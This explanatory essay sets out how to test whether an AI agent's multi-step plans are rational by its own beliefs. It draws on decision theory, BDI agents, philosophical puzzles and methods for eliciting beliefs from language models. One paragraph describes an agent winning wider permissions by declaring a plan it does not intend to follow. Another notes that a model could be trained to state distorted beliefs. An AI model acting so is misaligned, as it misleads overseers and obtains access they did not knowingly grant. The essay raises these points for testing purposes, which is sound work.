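# Plan rationality in AI agents: checking multi-step plans against the agent's own beliefs

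## Beliefs, plans and the question being asked

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, often over many steps. Its plan is rational if no other plan open to it would be better by its own beliefs about the world and its own preferences among outcomes. This idea comes from the theory of rational choice, which philosophers and economists developed with people in mind. A test for plan rationality looks for plans that are worse than an available alternative by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. This kind of failure is easiest to see in a case where several agents make the same visible mistake for different reasons.

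Suppose an online service has stopped responding. The two possible causes are the latest software update and a database failure, and the actual cause is the database failure. Three agents, each managing its own copy of the service, all roll back the update, which takes time and doesn't fix the problem.

- The mistaken agent is confident that the update is to blame. If it were right, rolling back would be the sensible repair.
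- The eccentric agent knows that the database has failed, but it cares more about running the old version of the software than about getting the service back. The rollback gives it what it wants.
- The muddled agent thinks the database is the likely culprit, wants only a working service, and could repair the database as quickly as it could roll back the update. It rolls back the update anyway.

Only the muddled agent fails a test of plan rationality. An operator would want to correct all three agents. Better information would correct the mistaken agent, and a different objective would correct the eccentric one. Neither would help the muddled agent, because its information and objective are already fine. The test relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable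 and whether its desires are appropriate, so an agent with dreadful aims can pass.

### Language model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web search. The program puts the task and a description of the tools in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. The model writes some reasoning and an action, say a command to print the end of a log file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes its next action. This loop continues until the task is finished or the program stops it.

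Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe the context window as a bounded working memory. They say the model has no privileged access to what it concluded ten steps ago and has to derive it again from the text. The same model may therefore act on different beliefs when its context window contains different text, so the unit to test is an instance, meaning a model together with the text in its context window.

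Small error rates add up over long tasks. Lawton and colleagues point out that a model with 90% reliability at each step would get through 30 steps without an error only about 4% of the time. That figure assumes errors are independent and never caught, so it is too low for an agent that sees the result of a failed command and can try again. But retrying only helps if the agent's next step takes account of what it has just learned.

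### Belief, utility and plan

Here, a belief is the probability an agent assigns to a possible state of the world. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome.

Judging a plan under uncertainty takes more than a ranking of outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose one fair coin toss leads to an outcome scored 2 or 4, and another to an outcome scored 0 or 5. The first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and comes out ahead. We therefore need to measure how much better one outcome is than another, which we can do using a person's preferences over gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the person is indifferent between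 Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and one agent's units can't be converted into another's without further assumptions. To say that one agent plans worse than another, a tester first has to put both on a common scale, for instance by writing the payoffs into the task.

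The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. For example, a walker might assign a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 8 to a dry walk with one and 0 to a soaking. If the probability of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of $10(1-p)$, while taking it gives 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it is better only when $p$ is below 0.2. At $p = 0.3$, leaving it is worth 7, so the walker who does so gives up 1 unit of expected utility. This shortfall is the regret of the choice, computed from the walker's own beliefs before anyone knows the weather.

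The same sum works for plans. Write $P(s)$ for the agent's probability of state $s$, and $\pi(s)$ for the outcome that plan $\pi$ leads to in that state. Then

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(\pi(s)), \qquad \text{regret}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}EU(\pi')-EU(\pi),$$

where the maximum runs over the plans available to the agent. A plan is rational by the agent's own beliefs and preferences when its regret is zero.

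A plan covers more than the next action. For example, "Read the database log; if it shows errors, repair the database; if it shows none, roll back the update" is a conditional plan, which specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. Judging the first step requires looking at the steps that follow. Reading the log is worth the delay if the next step depends on what the log contains, but it wastes time if the agent is going to roll back the update regardless.

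*Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues more generally that agents should select actions indirectly, by selecting the plans that prescribe them. It also argues that one cannot straightforwardly compare plans by their expected values, and that finding the optimal plan cannot be a realistic agent's objective, which is an objection to the definition above. The word "available" partly answers this objection, because measuring regret against a short list of plans that the agent had in front of it sets a modest standard. No real agent would meet the standard if the list included every repair procedure anyone could devise. The same plan can have very different regret depending on the list, so it matters a good deal which one a tester uses.

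### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and plan rationality

People often confuse these four properties. Weather forecasts illustrate the differences well. Suppose it rains on 3 days in 10.

- Accuracy is the closeness of a belief to the truth. If it rained today, a forecaster who gave rain 0.9 this morning was more accurate than one who gave it 0.6.
- Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies over many cases. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on three tenths of those days.
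- Coherence is agreement of a set of stated probabilities with the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain lacks it, since the two must add up to 1.
- Plan rationality concerns what the agent means to do, given its beliefs. A forecaster who gives rain 0.3 and takes the umbrella has it, at the utilities used above.

The forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. A colleague who says 0.8 before every wet day and 0.2 before every dry one is far more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.04 against 0.21 for the constant forecast. But the colleague is badly calibrated, because it rains on all of the 0.8 days when it should rain on four in five.

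Coherence is easier to achieve than calibration. A forecast of 0.99 for rain in a desert and 0.01 for no rain is coherent but almost certainly wrong. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being coherent, though examples are harder to construct. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 every day, but gives dry weather 0.8 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second turn out dry, it rains on 30% of days overall, so both sets of forecasts are calibrated. They are still incoherent, because each day's two probabilities add up to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

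The mistaken repair agent's plan is rational even though its beliefs are inaccurate. The calibrated forecaster's forecasts are sound, but leaving the umbrella at home is irrational because it averages 7 a day, when taking the umbrella would average 8. The forecaster still has a nicer walk without the umbrella on seven days in ten, so the success or failure of a single run is weak evidence about whether the plan was rational.

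An agent with incoherent beliefs is harder to check, because there is no single probability to use in the calculation. The earlier forecaster gave rain 0.7 and no rain 0.5, so $p$ is 0.7 by the first answer and 0.5 by the second. Taking the umbrella is better on both readings, so the plan passes. If the utilities put the tipping point at 0.6, taking the umbrella would be better only on the first reading, and the test would be inconclusive. So it makes sense to check coherence before computing any regret, or at least to check that the result is the same under different ways of making the numbers coherent.

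### Decision theory: reading beliefs off choices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1954, both inferred people's beliefs from their choices. If someone would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than win the same prize when it lands tails, that suggests they think heads is more likely. Savage laid down six axioms for preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with unique probabilities and with utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Ramsey had reached more or less the same result from different axioms, though without a full proof.

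This method can hide the kind of muddle that a test of plans should find. The muddled agent rolled back the update, so a theorist who assumes that it maximises expected utility will conclude that it blames the update or likes rollbacks. Either conclusion makes the rollback look rational, so the theorist's description leaves out the muddle.

Choices can still be inconsistent with each other. An agent that trades A for B, then B for C, and then pays to swap C for A ends up where it began with less money, and no assignment of utilities to the three things can explain those trades. But detecting a mismatch between a belief and a plan requires evidence of the belief besides the plan itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about Savage's definition of belief, which is that an instrumentally irrational person could think one event more likely than another and still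 not prefer to stake a prize on it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that probabilities derived from preferences need not be the agent's actual beliefs, though they hold that inference to the best explanation favours interpreting them as such.

### Bratman's plans and belief–desire–intention software

Decision theory in this form weighs a given set of options. The philosopher Michael Bratman studied what happens after the weighing. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape further reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives a computational reason for this. Deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions. Someone who has planned to attend a meeting does not need to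 keep weighing whether to go. She can work out how to get there and ignore options that would make her miss it.

Bratman and colleagues set two conditions that relate a plan to the agent's beliefs. The plan should be consistent with them, meaning that the agent could carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book afterwards. The plan should also be means–end coherent, meaning that as time passes, the agent fills it in with as much detail as she believes its success requires. A plan can meet both conditions and still fall short of plan rationality. As long as the muddled agent gives the update some chance of being at fault, rolling it back could restore the service in a world compatible with the agent's beliefs, and the plan has no missing step, but it is a worse bet than repairing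 the database.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalized Bratman's theory in logic and then implemented it in software, calling the approach belief–desire–intention, or BDI. Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intention equal status with belief and desire in a formal model. In a second paper that year, *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, they connected the model to decision theory. They start from a decision tree with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and split it into smaller trees, one for each way chance could turn out. Each smaller tree is a possible world, and the probabilities of these worlds represent the agent's beliefs. Payoffs attach to the paths that the agent considers worth pursuing, and the best paths become its intentions.

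Their example is a politician, Phil, who can keep his House seat for certain (worth 200) or run for the Senate (worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses). He can commission an opinion poll before choosing. With these values, running for the Senate is better only if his chance of winning is above one half. A poll is therefore useful to him if one result would put his chance above one half and the other would put it below, in which case his intention takes the form of a conditional plan.

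*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes software that keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures, alongside a queue of incoming events. On each cycle it generates options from the queue, adds some of them to its intentions, executes an action if one is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or found impossible. The designer sets how firmly the agent sticks to a plan in the meantime. Systems of this kind handled space-shuttle diagnosis and telecommunications networks. When the paper was written, one called OASIS was on trial at Sydney airport, where it ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once to sequence arriving aircraft.

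An engineer can read such a system's beliefs and intentions, but these may not be enough to compute a regret. To make the software fast enough, Rao and Georgeff had it store only plain facts about the current state of the world, without "either/or" statements or probabilities. If the agent has recorded that the database has failed, the engineer can't tell from that record how sure the agent is.

### Why a language model agent needs elicitation

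Rao and Georgeff also remark that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have separate data structures for them. A language model agent is an example, if it can be said to have beliefs at all, which is disputed. Nothing in the network is labelled as its probability that the database has failed, and the text the agent writes may or may not include a plan.

Lawton and colleagues tried to restore explicit stores of beliefs and plans by wrapping a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in a BDI loop. The loop records beliefs as named facts and plans as a graph of steps, each with a condition for checking that it succeeded. On 53 of the easiest questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the agent answered five (9.4%) correctly in a single pass, and starting it with a library of plans from earlier runs didn't change that figure. Over several rounds, with feedback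 on wrong answers, it got seven (13.2%) right at least once. These counts are too small to settle much, and the team attributed most of the failures to unreliable web search and poor use of tools. A more basic limit for checking plans against beliefs is that the model itself writes the entries in the belief store, so they are only further statements by the model, and it may not act on them.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting an agent to reveal its beliefs, preferences or plan. A tester can ask the agent for a probability, infer one from its choices in other situations, or look for traces of one in the network's internal activity. Asking is the simplest method. It yields a stated belief, which is the probability the agent reports and may differ from the one that guides its actions.

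## When a multi-step plan is rational by the agent's own beliefs

To compute the regret of a plan with several steps, a tester needs an exact account of what counts as a plan and of what happens when an agent carries one out. Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, gives one for a robot with unreliable sensors. He builds conditional plans from four pieces:

- doing nothing
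- a single action
- one plan followed by another
- "if C, then P, otherwise Q", where P and Q are plans and C is something the agent can observe.

Plans can contain other plans, so these pieces are enough for instructions of any finite length. They don't cover loops, such as "restart the service until it responds". Poole shows how to add loops, but a loop that never ends has no final outcome and therefore no utility.

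Poole scores a plan by considering every possible world. A world specifies everything the agent is unsure about, including how each chance event would turn out and whether each sensor would give a true reading, so a plan has only one outcome in each world. The plan's expected utility is, as before, the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each world.

In Poole's example, a robot has to get into a laboratory. The door is probably locked, the key is in one of two rooms, and the short routes pass a staircase that the robot has a 10% chance of falling down. One plan is to go to the first room and read a sensor that detects the key. If the sensor responds, the robot picks up the key and takes the long way round to the door. Otherwise it tries the other room. The plan is worth 1,090 if all goes well in the first room (1,000 for reaching the laboratory plus 90 for unused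 resources) and −810 if the robot falls at the start.

The robot's plan branches on the sensor reading because the robot can't branch on where the key really is. For the same reason, "repair whichever part is broken" is not an available plan for an agent that can't tell which part is broken. It would always succeed, so a tester who counted it as available would find regret in every plan the agent could actually carry out.

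Poole's probabilities describe the robot and its surroundings, and he notes that the robot needn't reason probabilistically to act well. A test of plan rationality instead uses the agent's own probabilities, so a plan can score well by the agent's beliefs but badly by its designer's.

### The repair example

An online service has failed. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a configuration fault and 0.3 to a database fault. It can make only one repair. The right repair is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Before the repair, the agent can run a diagnostic once, which subtracts 10 from the payoff. Whichever fault is present, the diagnostic identifies it correctly 90% of the time.

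Either fault could be present, and the diagnostic could be right or wrong about it, so there are four possible worlds. The table gives the value of each plan in each world.

| Plan | Configuration fault, diagnostic right (0.63) | Configuration fault, diagnostic wrong (0.07) | Database fault, diagnostic right (0.27) | Database fault, diagnostic wrong (0.03) | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
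| Repair configuration at once | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Repair database at once | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Test, then follow the result | 90 | −10 | 90 | −10 | 80 | 0 |
| Test, then repair configuration regardless | 90 | 90 | −10 | −10 | 60 | 20 |
| Test, then repair database regardless | −10 | −10 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Test, then do the opposite of the result | −10 | 90 | −10 | 90 | 0 | 80 |

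Listing every plan is practical with one diagnostic, but the list grows quickly with each added diagnostic. Five yes-or-no readings have 32 possible combinations, and there are more than four billion ways to assign one of two repairs to each combination. Working backwards through a decision tree avoids the list. In Rao and Georgeff's procedure, each end point of the tree takes the utility of its outcome. A point where chance decides takes the weighted average of the values of the points that follow it, and a point where the agent decides takes the value of the best option there. The calculation for the repair agent is as follows.

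1. Suppose the diagnostic names the configuration, which has a probability of 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The probability of a configuration fault is now 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. Repairing the configuration is the better choice, worth about 85.5 after the cost of the diagnostic.
2. Suppose the diagnostic names the database, which has a probability of 0.34. The probability of a database fault is now 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Repairing the database is worth about 69.4, against 10.6 for repairing the configuration.
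3. Running the diagnostic is therefore worth 0.66 × 85.5 + 0.34 × 69.4, which is 80.
4. The best the agent can do without the diagnostic is 70, so it should run the diagnostic and follow the result.

By the time the agent chooses a repair, it has spent the 10 either way, so the 10 makes no difference to that choice. This holds for expected-utility maximisers in general. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a formal model of AI agents in which such an agent ranks the branches ahead by the best prospect each one offers, whatever it chose in the past.

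The tree also shows which step makes a plan bad. Testing and then repairing the configuration whatever the result has a regret of 20, all of it from the step after a database reading. After a configuration reading, this plan makes the right repair. After a database reading, which has a probability of 34%, it makes a repair worth about 59 less than the alternative, and 34% of 59 is 20.

### When a diagnostic is worth its price

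Let $p$ be the agent's belief in the likelier fault, here the configuration. Repairing it at once is worth $100p$. Testing and following the result is worth 80 whatever $p$ is, because the diagnostic is equally reliable for both faults. So the diagnostic pays only if $100p$ is below 80, which means only if $p$ is below 0.8. More generally, if the diagnostic is right with probability $a$ and costs $c$, and the right repair is worth $V$, it pays only when

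$$p < a-\frac{c}{V}.$$

The value of information is how much a result improves the agent's expected utility before subtracting its cost. In the example it is $90-100p$ for $p$ between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.7 it is 20, so the agent should run the diagnostic, which costs 10. At 0.85 it is only 5, so the agent should skip the diagnostic, even though a database reading would still change which repair it makes. Above 0.9 the value is zero, because the agent would repair the configuration even after a database reading.

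At $p = 0.7$, skipping the diagnostic is irrational only if it costs the agent less than 20. An agent that expects the diagnostic to slow the service for other customers might put the cost at 25, and it would be right to skip it. A tester who assumed a cost of 10 would wrongly report a regret of 10. Small errors in measuring the agent's belief matter too. At a cost of 10, the regret of skipping falls from 10 to 2 if the belief is 0.78 instead of 0.7.

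The other error is running a test whose result cannot change the plan. "Test, then repair the configuration regardless" ends in the same repair as "repair the configuration at once" in every world, but the test lowers the payoff. However small that loss is, and whatever the agent believes about the fault, the plan is irrational unless the result has some other use. If the engineers want the reading for their records, for example, the payoffs in the table are incomplete.

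The second error is easier to prove once the tester knows the whole plan, but harder to spot in a single run. If the diagnostic points to the configuration and the agent repairs it, the agent may have followed the result or ignored it. By the agent's own beliefs, this will happen in 66% of runs. To tell whether the agent followed the result, the tester needs to know what it would have done if the diagnostic had pointed to the database.

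These calculations assume that the agent should maximise expected utility. Rao and Georgeff also apply a cautious rule called maximin, under which the agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, their politician stands for his safe House seat whatever the result of the opinion poll. A maximin repair agent would never pay for the diagnostic, because the worst outcome is 0 without it and −10 with it.

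The disagreement extends to free information. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to refuse a free result, since it can ignore the result. But agents that follow some other decision theories may pay to avoid free evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends such payments. An agent that consistently follows one of these theories could show regret in the repair example without being confused about its own plan. To count that regret as an error, the tester would need to argue for expected utility or tell the agent to maximise it.

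### What Bratman's requirements add

Bratman requires a plan to be consistent with the agent's beliefs and means–end coherent. These requirements concern whether the plan's parts fit together and whether the agent has filled in enough of them. A tester can apply both without using utilities.

Suppose an agent intends to restore a database tonight. It believes it needs a password from an engineer who leaves at five, but it does nothing to get the password. At noon the plan is only partial, which Bratman allows. By five the plan is means–end incoherent, because the agent has left out a step it believes it needs. Computing an expected utility wouldn't show whether the plan is rational, because the tester must first decide how the plan continues. The plan might be worth 100 if the agent asks for the password in time and 0 if it doesn't.

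When an agent has several plans, they need to be consistent with each other. For example, an agent handling two reports of the same failure might be able to make only one more repair, but plan to use it on the configuration in response to one report and on the database in response to the other. Each plan may look reasonable alone, but the agent can't carry out both. A tester who scored the plans together would find the conflict, because no available plan includes both repairs, but one who scored them separately would miss it. Rao and Georgeff's logic includes a related condition called "strong realism", which requires an agent that intends an option to also have it as a goal and believe that it is an option.

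Bratman also thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with John Broome's version of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain, and once there he could reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than never having left, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Expected utility can't rank the two original options, since it requires a common scale. An agent that picks one of them and sticks to it avoids the worse outcome of setting out and then turning back.

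Conversely, a plan can meet both requirements and still be a poor choice, like the muddled agent's rollback. Testing and then repairing the configuration regardless of the result meets both requirements but has a regret of 20, and repairing the database immediately meets both but has a regret of 50. So a tester would want to check for gaps and conflicts first, then compute regret for the complete plans that remain.

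### Professor Procrastinate

Working backwards assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. Tarsney's model makes this assumption, so the value of reaching a branch depends on the agent continuing to maximise expected utility. Real agents may expect to make worse choices later, and philosophers disagree about whether that expectation should affect what an agent does now.

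The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. A graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she agrees and doesn't do the work, the student will get no offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. The professor is able to do the work, but she wouldn't do it if she agreed.

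As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, actualists hold that what she would do matters, so she should decline. Possibilists hold that only what she could do matters, so she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. The debate is mostly about moral obligation given all the facts, but we can restate it for plan rationality in terms of her beliefs. Suppose agreeing and doing the work is worth 100 to her, declining is worth 60, and agreeing but not doing the work is worth 0. She gives a probability $q$ to doing the work if she agrees. If her prediction about what she would do counts, agreeing is worth $100q$, and she should decline when $q$ is below 0.6. If it doesn't count, she should agree even when $q$ is zero.

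Actualists point out that a possibilist who follows the advice to agree would bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew the professor well would tell her to decline. Christopher Woodard adds a case with no moral element. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board, so buying the ticket would waste her money. It is hard to believe that her fear is irrelevant to whether she should buy it.

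Possibilists can accept most of this. They say that the professor ought to agree and do the work, but that she ought to decline if she isn't going to do it. They also distinguish good advice from true advice. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to turn right.

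Their main complaint is that actualism excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to the student just because she herself is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

But ignoring predictions can also make a view too permissive. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy can play video games or read philosophy tonight, and the best thing he can do tomorrow is donate to charity. He will donate only if he reads tonight. Possibilism permits him to play video games because he could still donate afterward, even though he wouldn't.

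The repair agent could face a similar choice. Suppose it expects to repair the configuration whatever the diagnostic shows, but could write a script that runs the diagnostic and automatically makes the matching repair. If we ignore the agent's prediction about what it will do, writing the script is a waste of effort, because the agent could follow the result without one. If we take the prediction into account, its best option without the script is to repair the configuration immediately, which is worth 70. The script gives it the plan worth 80, so the script is worth up to 10. The second assessment seems more sensible.

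The agent may also be unsure whether it will follow the diagnostic's result. Let $f$ be the probability it assigns to following the result, and suppose that if it doesn't, it will repair the configuration whatever the result is. Running the diagnostic is then worth $80f+60(1-f)$, or $60+20f$. This is more than the 70 from an immediate repair only when $f$ is above one half, so an agent with a lower $f$ should skip the diagnostic.

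Some philosophers take a middle position on what makes an option available. Goldman came to think that a later act is available to someone only if wanting now to do it would lead her to do it when the time came. Securitists similarly hold that a future lapse affects what an agent should do now only if she can't now prevent it. Agreeing and then doing the work is available to the professor if deciding firmly today would lead her to do the work, but not if no decision she could make today would. If it is available, she has no excuse for declining.

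Jackson and Pargetter instead argue that the answer depends on which options we compare. The professor ought to agree and do the work if we compare whole courses of action, but she ought to decline if we compare only the replies she can give today. She can't both agree and decline, so they have to give up the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. This result is awkward for a theory of obligation, but less so for a tester, who can report one regret for a whole plan and another for its first step.

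### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists describe three ways of dealing with one's own future choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with the story of Ulysses, whose ship has to pass the sirens. Ulysses would most like to sail past unbound and continue home. His second choice is to get home after being tied to the mast, which would humiliate him, and his last is to stay on the sirens' island for good. He knows that if he sails unbound, the song will change his preferences and he will stay.

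A naive chooser treats every path through the decision tree as possible and sets off on the one that looks best. If Ulysses chose this way, he would sail past the Sirens unbound and never get home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and works backwards from there, which leads Ulysses to have himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it even if he would later prefer something else. Ulysses is unlikely to manage this, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants.

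A tester should separate two meanings of "naive". The naive Ulysses above knows that he will stay with the sirens but ignores it, so his plan doesn't fit his beliefs. The economist Le Yaouanq uses the word for people who underestimate how often they will deviate from their plans. Their plans may fit their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. A repair agent that is naive in this second sense runs the diagnostic because it expects to follow the result. If it then doesn't, it was wrong about itself, but its original plan was rational.

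Few people seem to be sophisticated in practice. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* used an experiment on dynamic decisions to tell the three types apart, and found slightly more naive subjects than resolute ones and very few sophisticated ones. This is evidence about how people behave, and doesn't show which approach is rational.

The case for sophistication is that a plan is only worth making if the agent will carry it out. The encyclopedia objects to resolute choice because it's unclear what it would mean for someone to act against her overall preferences just because she had planned to. If she cares about keeping commitments, her utilities should already reflect that. If she can't depart from the plan, she has no real choice at the later point in the tree.

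The three approaches agree for an ideal agent. The economist Peter Hammond argued that someone who maximises expected utility, has stable preferences and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule can plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. Such an agent has no lapses to predict. The repair agent is in this position if it expects to follow the diagnostic's result, and all three approaches then select the plan worth 80.

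Defenders of resolve have more to say about temptation. Someone might plan to save for retirement but prefer a small treat each time she could put money aside. Bratman thinks it can be rational for her to stick to the plan against her current preferences, because once the plan is over she would regret having given in, and that regret would not be misguided. In more recent work, he suggests that she may instead be under rational pressure to change those preferences. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that she needs resolve at all. In their example, someone writing an urgent memo takes a break to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will keep her from finishing in time, but enough of them will. The writer only needs to stop soon enough, whether or not she ever planned when to stop.

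### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a harder test for all these views. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. You would receive the money in the morning, and you wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. You can't hire a hypnotist or arrange an outside incentive to make yourself drink.

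Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so you will expect not to drink. It is hard to see how you could intend to do something you are confident you won't do, so it seems you can't get the money.

This violates the expected-utility formula's assumption that a plan's value depends only on what happens when the agent carries it out, because here the money depends on having the plan. The best outcome would be to intend to drink and then not drink, but you can't adopt that as a plan, because planning not to drink means you don't intend to drink. The best plan you could adopt is to drink, but you will have every reason to skip its last step.

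David Gauthier and Edward McClennen conclude that you should drink the toxin. They think that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves you best, even when it requires an act that is worse for you. A person who resolutely carries out plans that were worth adopting ends up a million dollars richer than one who reconsiders in the afternoon. Critics find it absurd to make yourself ill for nothing, and count this as a reason to reject the theory. Bratman's appeal to later regret doesn't obviously help Gauthier and McClennen here, since someone who has drunk the toxin could reasonably wish she had kept the money without drinking it.

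An operator might create a similar situation by giving a software agent wider permissions because of the plan it declares. Unlike Kavka's billionaire, who can tell what you really intend, the operator sees only what the agent declares, so the agent could get the permissions by declaring a plan it doesn't intend to follow. Before treating a declared plan as the agent's own, a tester would therefore need to know whether the agent gains anything by declaring it.

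### Counting predicted lapses

There is a good case for counting predicted lapses in a test of plan rationality, because the test checks whether a plan fits the agent's beliefs, and those include predictions about its own behaviour. Leaving these predictions out would mean recommending the diagnostic to an agent that is sure it will ignore the result. It would also leave the agent with no reason to write the script that would solve the problem.

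Given the possibilist's complaint, we still need to limit which of the agent's predictions about its own behavior count. An agent might expect to ignore the diagnostic only because it has already decided to. That prediction restates part of the plan, so using it to justify the plan would be circular. A tester should count a prediction only if the agent couldn't make it false by deciding differently now, which is roughly the securitist's condition.

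It also helps to compute regret twice, once with the agent's prediction of its own later actions held fixed and once with every later step treated as open. Take an agent that can't get itself to follow a database reading, knows this, and has no script. If it repairs the configuration at once, its regret is 0 with the prediction fixed and 10 with every later step open. It loses that 10 by being unreliable. If it instead declares that it will test and follow the result, its regret is 0 with every later step open and 10 with the prediction fixed, because it expects to end up with 60 after running the diagnostic when it could have had 70 by repairing at once.

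## Eliciting beliefs from a language model and checking their coherence

The calculations so far assumed that the repair agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a configuration fault. When the agent is a language model, a tester has to elicit this number, and a modest error can reverse the verdict, because the diagnostic is worth running only if the probability is below 0.8. Suppose the agent acts on 0.7 but reports 0.85. If it repairs the configuration without running the diagnostic, the tester will see nothing wrong with the plan, even though its regret is 10 at a probability of 0.7.

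### Asking for a number

A tester can elicit a stated belief by describing the evidence and asking for a probability between 0 and 1. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs, so that the model has no decision to justify. In experiments with people, stating a belief can change what the person does next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for the belief and the action in separate context windows, which is impossible with a person.

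The weakness of this method is that the probability a model states may be unrelated to anything else it does. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) could teach a model to state distorted probabilities while its decisions depend on something else.

A tester can also read a probability directly from the model instead of asking it to write one. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a small piece of text), so the tester can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared these first-token probabilities with written ones on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off. For 160 items with three possible labels each, they asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The two probabilities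 should add up to 1. The first-token sums were off by 0.293 on average and were usually too low, while the written sums were off by 0.122 and were more often too high. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The beliefs a tester finds in a model can therefore differ considerably depending on the method used.

### Words, bets and decision thresholds

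A tester can offer the model a scale of phrases, such as "unlikely" and "very likely", instead of asking for numbers. To use the answer in a calculation, the tester has to know what number the model attaches to each phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) investigates this by asking models for a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The expressions come from an earlier study of people, so the models' numbers can be compared directly with people's. Phrases are coarse even with a good conversion table. If "likely" covers everything from 0.65 to 0.85, we can't use it to decide whether the repair agent should run the diagnostic.

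Bets seem more promising, since the model has to put something at risk. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a pilot study in which models staked a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. Betting didn't significantly improve accuracy, but the size of the stake indicated the model's confidence.

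A stake is harder to turn into a probability because it also depends on how the bettor values coins. Suppose a bettor gives an event a probability of 0.7 and can bet on it at even odds. It will stake all its coins if it maximises its average wealth, but only 40% of them if it maximises the average logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to model caution. The tester therefore needs to know how the model values coins, and a model may not value fictional coins at all.

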